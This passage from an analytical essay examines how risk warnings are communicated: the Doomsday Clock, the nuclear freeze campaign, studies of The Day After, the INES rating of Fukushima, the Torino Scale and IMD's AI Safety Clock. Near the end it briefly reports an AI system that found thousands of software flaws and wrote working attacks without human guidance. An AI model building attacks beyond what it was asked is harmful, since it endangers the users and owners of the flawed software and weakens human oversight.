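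The defence is reasonable, since a symbol that editors in dozens of countries will put on the news every January is valuable. It would be a mistake to replace it with a more rigorous index that nobody noticed. But the Bulletin could keep the symbol and also publish how the members think each danger has changed and how much they disagree. Vaidyanathan's students asked for something similar, a rubric linking events to seconds. Separate judgements on each danger would be easier to produce than a rubric, and they would show readers whether a four-second move was due to nuclear weapons, climate change or AI.

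## Nuclear warnings in the 1980s and after

The Bulletin set the Doomsday Clock at four minutes to midnight in 1981 and at three in 1984. Between those years, millions of Americans voted, marched or signed petitions against the nuclear arms race. The period is a good test of what makes people act on a warning, because campaigners proposed a remedy as well as describing the danger. About 100 million people also watched a television film about nuclear war, and researchers conducted dozens of studies of its effect on viewers.

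### The freeze campaign

In 1979 several American peace groups were calling on the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, thought they should ask the Soviet Union to stop as well. That December, Forsberg told a meeting of activists that if they called on both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

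Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft built mainly to carry them. Facing South (1982), which printed the demand, called the idea "consciously simple" because it left the harder work of reversing the arms race to later negotiations.

Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put the proposal on the ballot in November 1980, sooner than the movement's leaders wanted, and won in 59 of 62 towns. They had called it a "moratorium", but one of the organisers, interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, says they later switched to "freeze" because it was a better term. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people, by Wittner's count, demonstrated in New York, then the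 largest political rally in American history. Campaigners also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the American electorate. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) reports that more than 11 million people voted for it, and that it won in nine of the ten states and all but three of the local votes. Arizona rejected it. The freeze won 66 per cent of the vote in New Jersey, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, but only 52.3 per cent in California, where President Reagan had spoken against it. None of these votes could bind the federal government. In Oregon, where 61.5 per cent voted in favour, the measure required the governor to write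 to the president (Matassa, 1982, *Oregon awaits the freeze*).

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982. The House passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Republican-majority Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election. Press coverage declined after 1983, and the movement had dwindled by the late 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

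Wittner nevertheless counts the campaign as a success, and the best evidence is the testimony of Reagan's officials. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House thought the movement could make it lose votes in Congress on new weapons, and perhaps the 1984 election. McFarlane chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who toured the country to argue against the freeze. Reagan also changed his language in April 1982, a month after the senators' announcement, when he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

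The link to the arms treaties is weaker. They came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the American movement was already shrinking. Wittner replies that Gorbachev was a convert, who often met Western peace activists and credited antiwar organisations with shaping his thinking. That is evidence of influence, but Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to want fewer weapons, and nobody can say what another Soviet leader would have done with the same advice.

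### What the demand added to the warning

In Witte's model of fear appeals, people act on a danger only if they believe that a remedy works and that they can help carry it out. The freeze encouraged both beliefs. Anyone could understand a demand to stop the buildup, even though few voters could judge how many warheads were enough. Because the demand applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union and included verification, people who feared the Soviet Union as much as the bomb could support it. The campaign also gave people small things to do locally, such as voting at a town meeting, and they could see the result the next day.

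In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of how Americans thought about nuclear war. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. Most Americans did not expect to survive such a war, yet they seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying, believes nothing she does will change the odds, and goes on with her normal life.

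Activists held only somewhat stronger views than everyone else. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war every day, in concrete detail, and in believing that citizens acting together could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could live through it. Both groups took the threat seriously, and each acted on the remedy it believed in. These are correlations, however, and some activists may have come to believe in political action because they had taken part in a campaign that was winning.

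Forsberg had found a demand that most Americans already agreed with, so the campaign did not need to change many minds about policy. Five polls in 1983 found average support for the freeze of 72 per cent, almost exactly as in 1982, and Fiske cites evidence that support for a mutual halt had held firm since 1945. The campaign gave supporters ways to express their view, but most did no more than agree, and the 2.3 million signatures came from about one American in a hundred.

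Americans also had limited faith in a nuclear freeze. As many as eight in ten supported one in 1982, but about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how Americans received *The Day After*.

### The Day After

The ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States, on 20 November 1983. The film follows people in and around Kansas City through the attack and the sickness and hunger afterwards, when the government can do little for them, and it does not propose any policy.

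Campaigners and their opponents both expected the broadcast to have a large effect. Freeze groups obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and trained members to give interviews. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Doctors cleared their schedules for the next day. Volunteers staffed telephone lines for distressed viewers, but Overpeck found that the lines received few calls.

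In the broadest study, conducted on the night of the broadcast, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples of Americans before the film and again after it. *Before and after the day after* reports their results. Adams (1984) lists the questions in an earlier version of the work, *Before and After "The Day After"*. They covered defence spending, the freeze, disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and whether people felt they could personally do anything about it. The film did not transform views on weapons or war. The one surprising change was a rally of support for Reagan. Secretary of State George Shultz may have contributed to this by appearing on ABC immediately after the film to say that preventing such a war was already American policy.

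Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used a different design and reached a different conclusion. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, were less keen to survive one, and had less faith in their ability to help prevent one. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

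Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the weeks of publicity beforehand. If they are right, part of the film's effect came before it aired on 20 November, and a survey that first questioned people that evening would have missed it. But because non-viewers changed too, other causes are harder to rule out, such as the dispute that autumn over new American missiles in West Germany.

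Other studies were local. Cross and Saxe (1984), in *The Day After*, surveyed 435 people in the Boston area. Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. With samples this small, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 12 percentage points between the two surveys. No study of that size can rule out a modest effect, so the pattern across the studies is more informative than any single result.

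Fiske's review reports that people had a bleaker picture of nuclear war after the film. They expected less food, medical care and shelter, fewer survivors and less chance of rebuilding the country. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were the most likely to say that they had learned a lot. Some people, particularly those with less education, were more worried for at least a couple of weeks, though not every study found this. People also thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks. Fiske calls this a rise in salience, but it does not show how people ranked nuclear war against dangers such as unemployment or crime.

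Fiske cites 14 reports, none of which found that the film affected preferences about nuclear policy. The reports used national, local and classroom samples and intervals ranging from minutes to months. Activism hardly changed either. Some viewers telephoned anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information, but Congress and the newspapers did not receive large numbers of protests. Fiske also concludes that the film had essentially no effect on people's belief in their own political influence, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found that this belief weakened. Neither result suggests that the film gave viewers the sense of efficacy that distinguished activists.

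The film's lack of effect on policy views has two good explanations. About three-quarters of Americans already supported a freeze, so there were few people left to convert. The film also showed only the danger, which viewers could take as support for whatever policy they already preferred. Overpeck describes a television news programme that interviewed two politically active families about the film. The family that favoured the freeze thought the film would wake people up, while the family that favoured deterrence called it propaganda, and one of them said it had not changed his opinion at all.

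### The film's reputation

Many people still credit the film with much more. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) gives it "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". The studies partly support this claim if it refers to how people pictured nuclear war, but contradict it if it refers to their opinions about what the government should do.

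The claim that the film changed policy depends on its effect on one viewer, Ronald Reagan. He saw it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". But Reagan had been saying since April 1982, about eighteen months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won. The same diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, goes on to restate his existing policy, which was to prevent nuclear war by maintaining a deterrent.

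Reagan's next actions were consistent with his diary. He went ahead with the new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence, and Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. The film may have had a slower effect by strengthening his wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which he told Shultz that autumn he might propose. Wittner attributes that remark to the widespread protests in America and Western Europe at the time, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

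### One minute of nuclear winter

Researchers who ran surveys on *The Day After* could not randomly assign people to watch the broadcast. Forty years later, Ingram (2023), a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, tested a nuclear warning with a control group. For the study, *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram recruited 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through the online survey company Prolific.

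The warning concerned nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for up to a decade and cause worldwide famine. Half the people in each country first answered questions about what they knew of the theory, then looked at two infographics for one minute. The infographics used figures from a 2022 paper that estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. Scientists disagree about the size of the effect, and Ingram told participants so. The other half saw none of this.

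Everyone then read mock news reports in which Ukraine fired missiles deep into Russia, and Russia detonated three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They rated five possible responses, from economic sanctions to a nuclear strike on Russia. In the United States, 158 of the 750 uninformed people supported a nuclear strike, against 131 of the 750 who had seen the infographics. In Britain the numbers were 157 and 135. (Ingram swaps the two countries' figures in one passage, but this version fits the national totals better.)

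Ingram describes these as falls of 16 and 13 per cent. In percentage points, the falls are 3.6 among Americans (from 21.1 to 17.5 per cent) and 2.9 among Britons (from 20.9 to 18.0 per cent). Ingram also states that the results are statistically significant at the 95 per cent level, but neither country's result reaches that level on its own in a standard test on the published counts. If the infographics had no effect, a gap at least as large as the American one would occur about 8 times in 100, and one at least as large as the British about 15 times in 100. For the two countries combined, support fell from 21.0 to 17.7 per cent, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about twice in 100. The infographics therefore probably reduced support a little.

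The report's summary gives more prominence to a fall of one third among supporters of the governing parties. Among American Democrats, 96 people in the uninformed group supported a nuclear strike, compared with 66 in the informed group. That difference of 30 is larger than the difference of 27 for the whole American sample, so support among other Americans as a whole did not fall. Democrats may be more responsive to this information, but the theory of nuclear winter gives no reason to expect that, and a survey with many subgroups will usually contain one with a striking result.

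It is also unclear which part of the message worked. The infographics gave deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, and the informed group had already spent time estimating how many people a nuclear war would kill. Ingram asked everyone how much the risk of a global famine had affected their answers, but does not report the replies, which could have helped to settle this. Other work makes some effect plausible. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, from the campaign group World BEYOND War, summarises American survey experiments from 2018 in which vivid information about the effects of an attack also lowered support for nuclear strikes.

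Few of Ingram's participants knew much about nuclear winter beforehand. Only 3.2 per cent in Britain and 7.5 per cent in the United States said they understood it well from recent media coverage, while 5.4 and 9.1 per cent remembered it from the debates of the 1980s.

### Whether decision-makers listen

A change in public opinion can affect the use of nuclear weapons only if the people who advise on it or order it pay attention. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 103 British parliamentarians and on government employees in policy roles, 406 of them British and 420 American. Each participant imagined being the national security adviser and read secret memoranda about three crises. The researchers randomly varied one detail, whether a poll showed strong public support for a nuclear response or strong opposition to it.

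In the first crisis, Iran attacks American or British bases with chemical weapons and kills thousands of troops and civilians. The president or prime minister can retaliate with nuclear or conventional missiles, and the nuclear ones are more likely to destroy Iran's chemical stockpile. In the second, North Korea uses nuclear weapons against an aircraft carrier group and a South Korean port. In the third, Pakistan uses nuclear weapons against Indian forces, and the participant judges whether India will reply in kind. The table gives the results for Iran and India, first with a public opposed to nuclear use and then with a public in favour.

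| Group | Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Thought their own leader likely to prefer one | Thought India likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | 34% → 57% | 48% → 67% | 61% → 82% |
| UK officials | 26% → 42% | 37% → 59% | 58% → 83% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% → 35% | 23% → 36% | 64% → 77% |

Public support made every group more willing to advise a nuclear strike on Iran. The result for parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because so few took part. The effects were about as large as in earlier experiments on conventional force, in which public support raised backing for military action by 15 to 19 points among Israeli legislators, British parliamentarians and American officers.

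Public opinion mattered less once an enemy had used nuclear weapons. In the North Korean crisis, which concerned retaliation as Ingram's scenario did, public support raised the share of officials who would advise a nuclear strike by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British officials. The North Korean memoranda described a public either 83 per cent in favour or 83 per cent against, a difference of at least 66 points in support. Ingram found a change of about 3 points. If officials responded in proportion, a change of that size would shift the share advising a strike by about half a point.

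The experiment may overstate how much opinion would count in a real crisis. The poll was one of a few facts in a short text, whereas an actual adviser would also have intelligence reports, allies and military plans to consider. Real polls are also rarely so lopsided. Most participants were ordinary government employees recruited online, who were unlikely ever to give such advice. Still, the study is better evidence than the timing of Reagan's speeches, because only the poll differed between the groups.

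It also gives campaigners reason to be cautious, because a public that wants nuclear weapons used can push officials towards using them. Smetana and colleagues cite an experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which more than half of Americans preferred a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to a costly ground invasion. Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons criticised the 2025 study. Herzog, who co-wrote it, defended its methods in *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading* (2026) and called for analysis to be kept separate from advocacy.

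## Scales with defined levels: nuclear accidents and asteroids

The Bulletin's board sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement, while nuclear regulators and astronomers use graded scales. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades nuclear accidents from 0 to 7, and the Torino Scale grades possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10. Vaidyanathan's students could not tell how the board turned events into seconds, and published rules would have made that clear. But officials can follow such rules correctly and still leave the public confused, as they did in Japan in 2011.

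### How the nuclear event scale works

After several nuclear accidents in the 1980s attracted press attention around the world, officials wanted to explain such events consistently across countries. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, and the Nuclear Energy Agency, which belongs to a group of mostly wealthy countries, convened the experts who designed INES. The experts drew on scales already in use in France and Japan and used the earthquake scales as a model. In slides from 2006, the IAEA said that INES increases "credibility and reassurance", among other things.

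The IAEA's user's manual, *INES* (2009), gives the rules. The table shows the levels, with approximate boundaries for releases of radioactive material to the air in terabecquerels. One terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second.

| Level | Official name | Release (terabecquerels of iodine-131) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Over 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000–50,000 | Explosion of a waste tank at a reprocessing plant |
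| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500–5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | No threshold | Worker with radiation burns to one hand |
| 2 | Incident | No threshold | Electrician caught in a hospital's radiotherapy beam |
| 1 | Anomaly | No threshold | Member of the public exposed above the annual limit |

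Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below it, and the boundaries for releases and the rules for smaller events both follow that pattern exactly. For example, an event is at Level 2 if one member of the public receives a dose above 10 millisieverts, Level 3 if ten people do, and Level 4 if a hundred do.

National officials judge each event on three criteria: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers and controls inside a plant, and defence in depth, which covers near misses in which some safety systems failed but others prevented any harm. The final rating is the highest of the three results. A near miss cannot rate above Level 3, and damage inside a plant cannot rate above Level 5. Levels 6 and 7 depend entirely on how much radioactive material escapes.

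Some isotopes do far more harm than others, so the manual converts every release into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000. One worked example, a fire in a graphite reactor, matches the details of the Windscale fire of 1957. The fire released 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 of caesium-137. Multiplying the caesium by 40 and adding the iodine gives 1,300 to 2,300, which is Level 5. The manual rates large accidents by release rather than dose because a quick evacuation can keep doses low, which would make a grave accident look minor.

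A small release can also produce a high rating. In another example, which matches the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, two people broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source for scrap, and several families took home fragments of the glowing caesium. The release was only about a hundredth of the amount required for Level 4, but the accident is rated Level 5 because four people died. One death is enough for Level 4, and more than three deaths raise the rating by one level.

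INES covers only civil accidents, and its manual excludes sabotage and other malicious acts. Countries use the scale voluntarily and rate their own events. The IAEA's public guide, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, tells them not to use ratings to compare countries or to trigger an emergency response. People living near a damaged reactor therefore can't tell from the INES level whether to leave.

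### Fukushima, from Level 4 to Level 7

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling. The next day the Japanese authorities put the accident at reactor 1 at Level 4. They were also evacuating some 170,000 people from within 20 kilometres of the plant, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011). According to the manual, however, a Level 4 release probably requires no protective action beyond local food controls.

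The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) lists the new ratings that the authorities issued on 18 March. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were each at Level 5 because of core damage, and the loss of cooling in reactor 4's spent fuel pool was at Level 3. On 12 April Japan's nuclear regulator, then part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), rated the three reactors together at Level 7.

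The regulator published its calculation in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). It estimated that the reactors had released 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. The caesium is equivalent to about 240,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, for a total of roughly 370,000, or seven times the threshold for Level 7. A separate government commission worked backwards from radiation measurements and estimated a total of 630,000. Outsiders could check both calculations, which is not possible with the Clock.

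The accident had not become worse since the earlier ratings. The Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta explained to Americans in *INES Scale Reassessment of the Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi* (2011) that most of the material had escaped in the first few days and that radiation in the air had been falling since. The regulator had based the Level 5 ratings on core damage, which cannot raise a rating above Level 5, and only later had an estimate of the release. Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* links the higher rating partly to the decision to treat three reactors as one event, but that decision cannot have changed the level. If three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels between them, at least one must have released more than 120,000, which is enough for Level 7 on its own.

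*The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014), a guide written partly in response to the accident, reconstructs what anyone could have known in the first days. Cooling had failed, which put the event at Level 3 for defence in depth. Because the instruments had no power, core damage could have been anywhere from Level 0 to Level 5, and the release anywhere from Level 0 to Level 7. The evidence therefore supported only an overall range of Level 3 to Level 7. The IAEA now suggests that officials in this position announce "at least Level 3", and then "at least Level 5" once they know that a core has melted.

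The agency warns that frequent changes of rating may give the impression that nobody understands the situation or has it under control. The Japanese authorities gave a single figure each time and had to replace it twice. Giving a minimum rating would have avoided some of that, since "at least Level 3" was true on 12 March and still true a month later.

Fukushima's final rating was Level 7, the same as Chernobyl's, but its release was much smaller. By METI's figures, Chernobyl released 5.2 million terabecquerels and Fukushima between 7 and 12 per cent as much. They share a rating because Level 7 has no upper limit. If the tenfold steps continued, Chernobyl would be at Level 9, and Fukushima at Level 7 or 8 depending on the estimate. The Clock has little room left near midnight for a similar reason. Wikipedia cites a study that found INES ratings inconsistent and incomplete and suggested that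 a continuous scale, like those used for earthquakes, might be better. Such a scale would have clearly shown the difference between the two accidents.

### What the ratings did to public understanding

Denis Flory, a deputy director general of the IAEA and one of the officials responsible for INES, told a conference in Madrid that the scale had not played its part as a communication tool (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). The head of the agency had already asked its advisers to make the scale more effective, according to *Director general to set out post-Fukushima action plan* (Nuclear News, 2011).

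The Atomic Energy Society of Japan warned in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) that many people might misunderstand the Level 7 announcement, and stressed that conditions at the plant had not changed. In the United States, Merrifield wrote in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (2011) that the announcement heightened international concern, including concern that things could get worse.

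Studies of the press give firmer evidence. Perko, Prezelj and colleagues (2018), in *Fukushima Through the Prism of Chernobyl*, analysed 1,340 articles that 12 newspapers in Belgium, Italy, Norway, Russia, Slovenia and Spain published in the first two months after the Fukushima accident. Chernobyl appeared in 37 per cent of them. The share fell from 40 per cent in the first week to 21 per cent in the fourth, then rose to more than half in the seventh. The Level 7 rating came in the fifth week, but the twenty-fifth anniversary of Chernobyl fell in the seventh, so the rise can't be attributed to the rating alone. Journalists also hardly needed the rating to make the comparison. On 12 March, a month before Fukushima reached Level 7, a Belgian headline read "The ghost of Chernobyl".

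Television coverage offers a clearer sign of an effect. Perko and colleagues cite Katchanovski's analysis of American and Canadian networks, which mostly presented Fukushima as less severe than Chernobyl. When Fukushima's rating rose to 7, many of their reports noted a similarity between the accidents for the first time. Chernobyl killed 31 workers and firefighters through high doses of radiation, while a United Nations committee had found no radiation deaths from Fukushima by 2013. INES is not designed to show this difference in health effects, because the rating does not account for the wind, the number of people nearby or the success of any evacuation. These studies counted what journalists published but did not measure what audiences believed or whether they trusted the regulator less.

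Confusion returned in August 2013, when 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water leaked from a tank at the plant and the Japanese regulator rated the leak at Level 3, officially a "serious incident". Ozawa (2013) reported in *Japan should stop 'confusing messages' on Fukushima* that the IAEA asked why Japan had rated this leak but not similar earlier ones, and advised against rating every leak during a clean-up that could take 40 years. The regulator's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, complained that some foreign media called the situation serious "just because it is scaled at level 3", which he thought showed that they did not understand the scale.

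### The Torino Scale

Officials use INES to rate events that have already happened. The Torino Scale is closer to what the Clock's makers want, because astronomers use it to rate asteroid impacts that may never happen. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the scale, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999.

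An object's level depends on the probability that it will hit the Earth and on the energy of the impact, which depends on its size and speed. At Level 0 a collision is effectively impossible, or the object is so small that it would burn up in the atmosphere. Level 1 covers routine discoveries with an extremely small chance of collision. Levels 2 to 4 cover closer passes. Levels 3 and 4 both require at least a 1 per cent chance of collision, but a Level 3 object could cause local destruction and a Level 4 object could devastate a region. Levels 5 to 7 are for serious but still uncertain threats from larger objects. At Levels 8 to 10 a collision is certain, with local, regional or global effects. Level 10 means a climatic catastrophe that "may threaten the future of civilization", as quoted in Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space*.

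The original wording caused trouble almost at once. Plus Magazine's *Near miss or normal* described false alarms in the press about objects at Level 1, then the highest level any object had reached. Astronomers had since moved all but one down to 0. The text for Level 1 said an object "merits careful monitoring". This was an instruction to astronomers, but other people could read it as a warning. Levels 2 to 4 were described as "meriting concern". Critics said the scale was frightening people, which Binzel called "the opposite of what was intended" in MIT's *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*.

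Astronomers worldwide discussed new wording for nearly a year, according to MIT News (2005). They kept the numbers, colours and calculations, but changed the label for Levels 2 to 4 to "meriting attention by astronomers" and stressed that further observations will very likely move an object to Level 0. The change was sensible because it told readers who ought to respond and what would probably happen next. However, astronomers seem to have made it in response to press coverage and complaints rather than to any test of how readers understood the two versions.

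### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 55 metres wide with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact would release about 8 megatons of energy, more than 500 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again*. That is enough to destroy a city but not a region, so the asteroid reached Level 3 once the probability of impact passed 1 per cent. Apophis, a larger asteroid, reached Level 4 in 2004 with a slightly lower probability.

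| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact (NASA) | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | 1.3% | 3 |
| 7 February | 2.2% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The first two figures come from The Weather Network's *Impact odds continue to rise for 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) notes that the peak of 3.1 per cent was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. On the same day, the European Space Agency (ESA) separately calculated 2.8 per cent, which also gave Level 3. A full moon had just kept astronomers from observing the faint asteroid for a week. When they resumed, the probability halved overnight, and within five days it was close to zero.

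The probability climbed for three weeks because astronomers were learning more about the asteroid's path, though the rise could look like a growing danger. After a few observations, astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere within a long stretch of space on a given date. Suppose that stretch is a million kilometres long, that every point on it is equally likely, and that the Earth lies on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. New observations then rule out 600,000 kilometres of the stretch, leaving 400,000 kilometres that still include the Earth. The chance rises to 3.2 per cent because the Earth takes up a larger share of what remains, although the asteroid's path has not changed.

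Suppose the next observations narrow the remaining 400,000 kilometres to one of four equal parts. There is a one-in-four chance that this part contains the Earth, in which case the probability of a hit jumps to 12.7 per cent. Otherwise it falls to zero. The average of these outcomes is still 3.2 per cent, so astronomers have no reason to expect a further rise just because the number has been rising. In practice, some positions are more likely than others, which is why the figure for 2024 YR4 fell in steps. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives the same basic explanation, that a growing share of the remaining possible orbits led to an impact until new observations ruled almost all of them out.

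The warning was not a mistake, since about 97 in 100 objects with a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth should miss it. Headlines about a "city-killer" whose odds had risen "yet again" made this harder to see, though Live Science told readers that the odds would probably drop to zero. The Torino text for Level 3 also calls for attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away, as this one was. Officials also had a procedure to follow, which ended with the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025), a formal notice to the United Nations and to the group of space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect an asteroid.

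### What a rule-based scale needs

Both scales start from something that instruments can measure. INES officials convert radiation into an equivalent amount of iodine, in terabecquerels. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position and brightness, and calculate its path from the laws of motion. For nuclear war, analysts can count warheads and model the damage, but they can't calculate the probability of a launch this way, because it depends on what a few leaders decide under pressure. For advanced AI, researchers can score a system on tests, but they have no accepted factor for converting the score into either expected deaths or a chance of losing control, like the one regulators use to convert caesium into its iodine equivalent.

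Astronomers can also check each estimate of an orbit against new observations on the next clear night, and over the years they can check their method against hundreds of objects. Nuclear crises are rare and secret, and outsiders may not learn for decades how close one came to war, as with the Vasili Arkhipov incident in 1962. Researchers can test an AI system as often as they like, but the developer may replace it within months, and the results may not apply to the next one. Publishing a level can also change the danger from nuclear weapons or AI, while it has no effect on an asteroid's course. A government that learns that war is at "Level 7" might negotiate, or might put its missiles on alert.

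The Torino Scale also has a stated response for each level, from no action up to international planning. INES has none, by design, which is one reason its ratings were of so little use to people near Fukushima. No scale of nuclear danger sets out what citizens should do at each level. Some AI companies have published frameworks that tie safeguards to levels of capability, which partly meets this condition. But the company usually decides whether its own system has reached a level, much as a ministry with an interest in nuclear power rated Fukushima, and the safeguards are steps for the company to take, not for the public.

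It would be easier to grade events that have already happened, such as false alarms in nuclear warning systems or accidents involving AI. Officials could borrow the idea of defence in depth and rate each event by how many safeguards failed and how many remained. But they would have to drop the INES limit on near misses, which would cap the Cuban missile crisis at Level 3 because nobody fired a nuclear weapon at an enemy.

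## AI clocks and report cards

At least two organisations publish summary indicators of AI risk, although there is no accepted way to convert AI test results into a chance of disaster. IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs an AI Safety Clock, modelled on the Doomsday Clock, to indicate the size of the danger. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that has funded some of the Bulletin's reporting on AI, publishes a report card on what each company building the most advanced systems is doing about that danger.

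### The IMD clock

IMD launched its clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD (2024) described midnight as the point when "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could inflict significant harm on humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and IMD calls it uncontrolled when it operates without human oversight. This midnight is milder than the Bulletin's because it marks when serious harm becomes possible rather than when it occurs. A year later, IMD (2025) changed the definition to the moment when uncontrolled AGI "could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests", which is partly circular.

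The school assesses AI on three dimensions, explained on its *AI Safety Clock* web page. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems. Autonomy is how far it can work without human input. Execution is its ability to act on the world, for example through robots, power grids or weapons. The table lists every reading with the main reasons IMD gave. Several of these reasons concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

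| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models; early agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents; Chinese models; military ties |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap, powerful open models; US deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | Widespread business use of agents; AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in mainstream products; the Pentagon's AI strategy |

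IMD (2026) announced the move to 18 minutes, and the school's page still showed that reading in September 2026. By then Mythos, a system from the AI company Anthropic, had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks on them without human guidance. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both events seem relevant to a clock about uncontrolled AI, but IMD updates it only every few months and so may yet take them into account.

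### From news feeds to minutes

IMD draws its evidence from expert opinion, manual research, and what it calls a proprietary dashboard, which follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. It dismisses most predictions about AGI as "speculative opinions" and describes its own approach as more rigorous.

Yet IMD does not publish the rule it uses to convert the evidence into minutes. It gives no scores or weights for the three dimensions, and it does not explain how it combines expert opinion with the data or why the clock started at 29 minutes. Its review of the clock's first year describes each dimension at every update, but only in phrases such as "early signs of agents".

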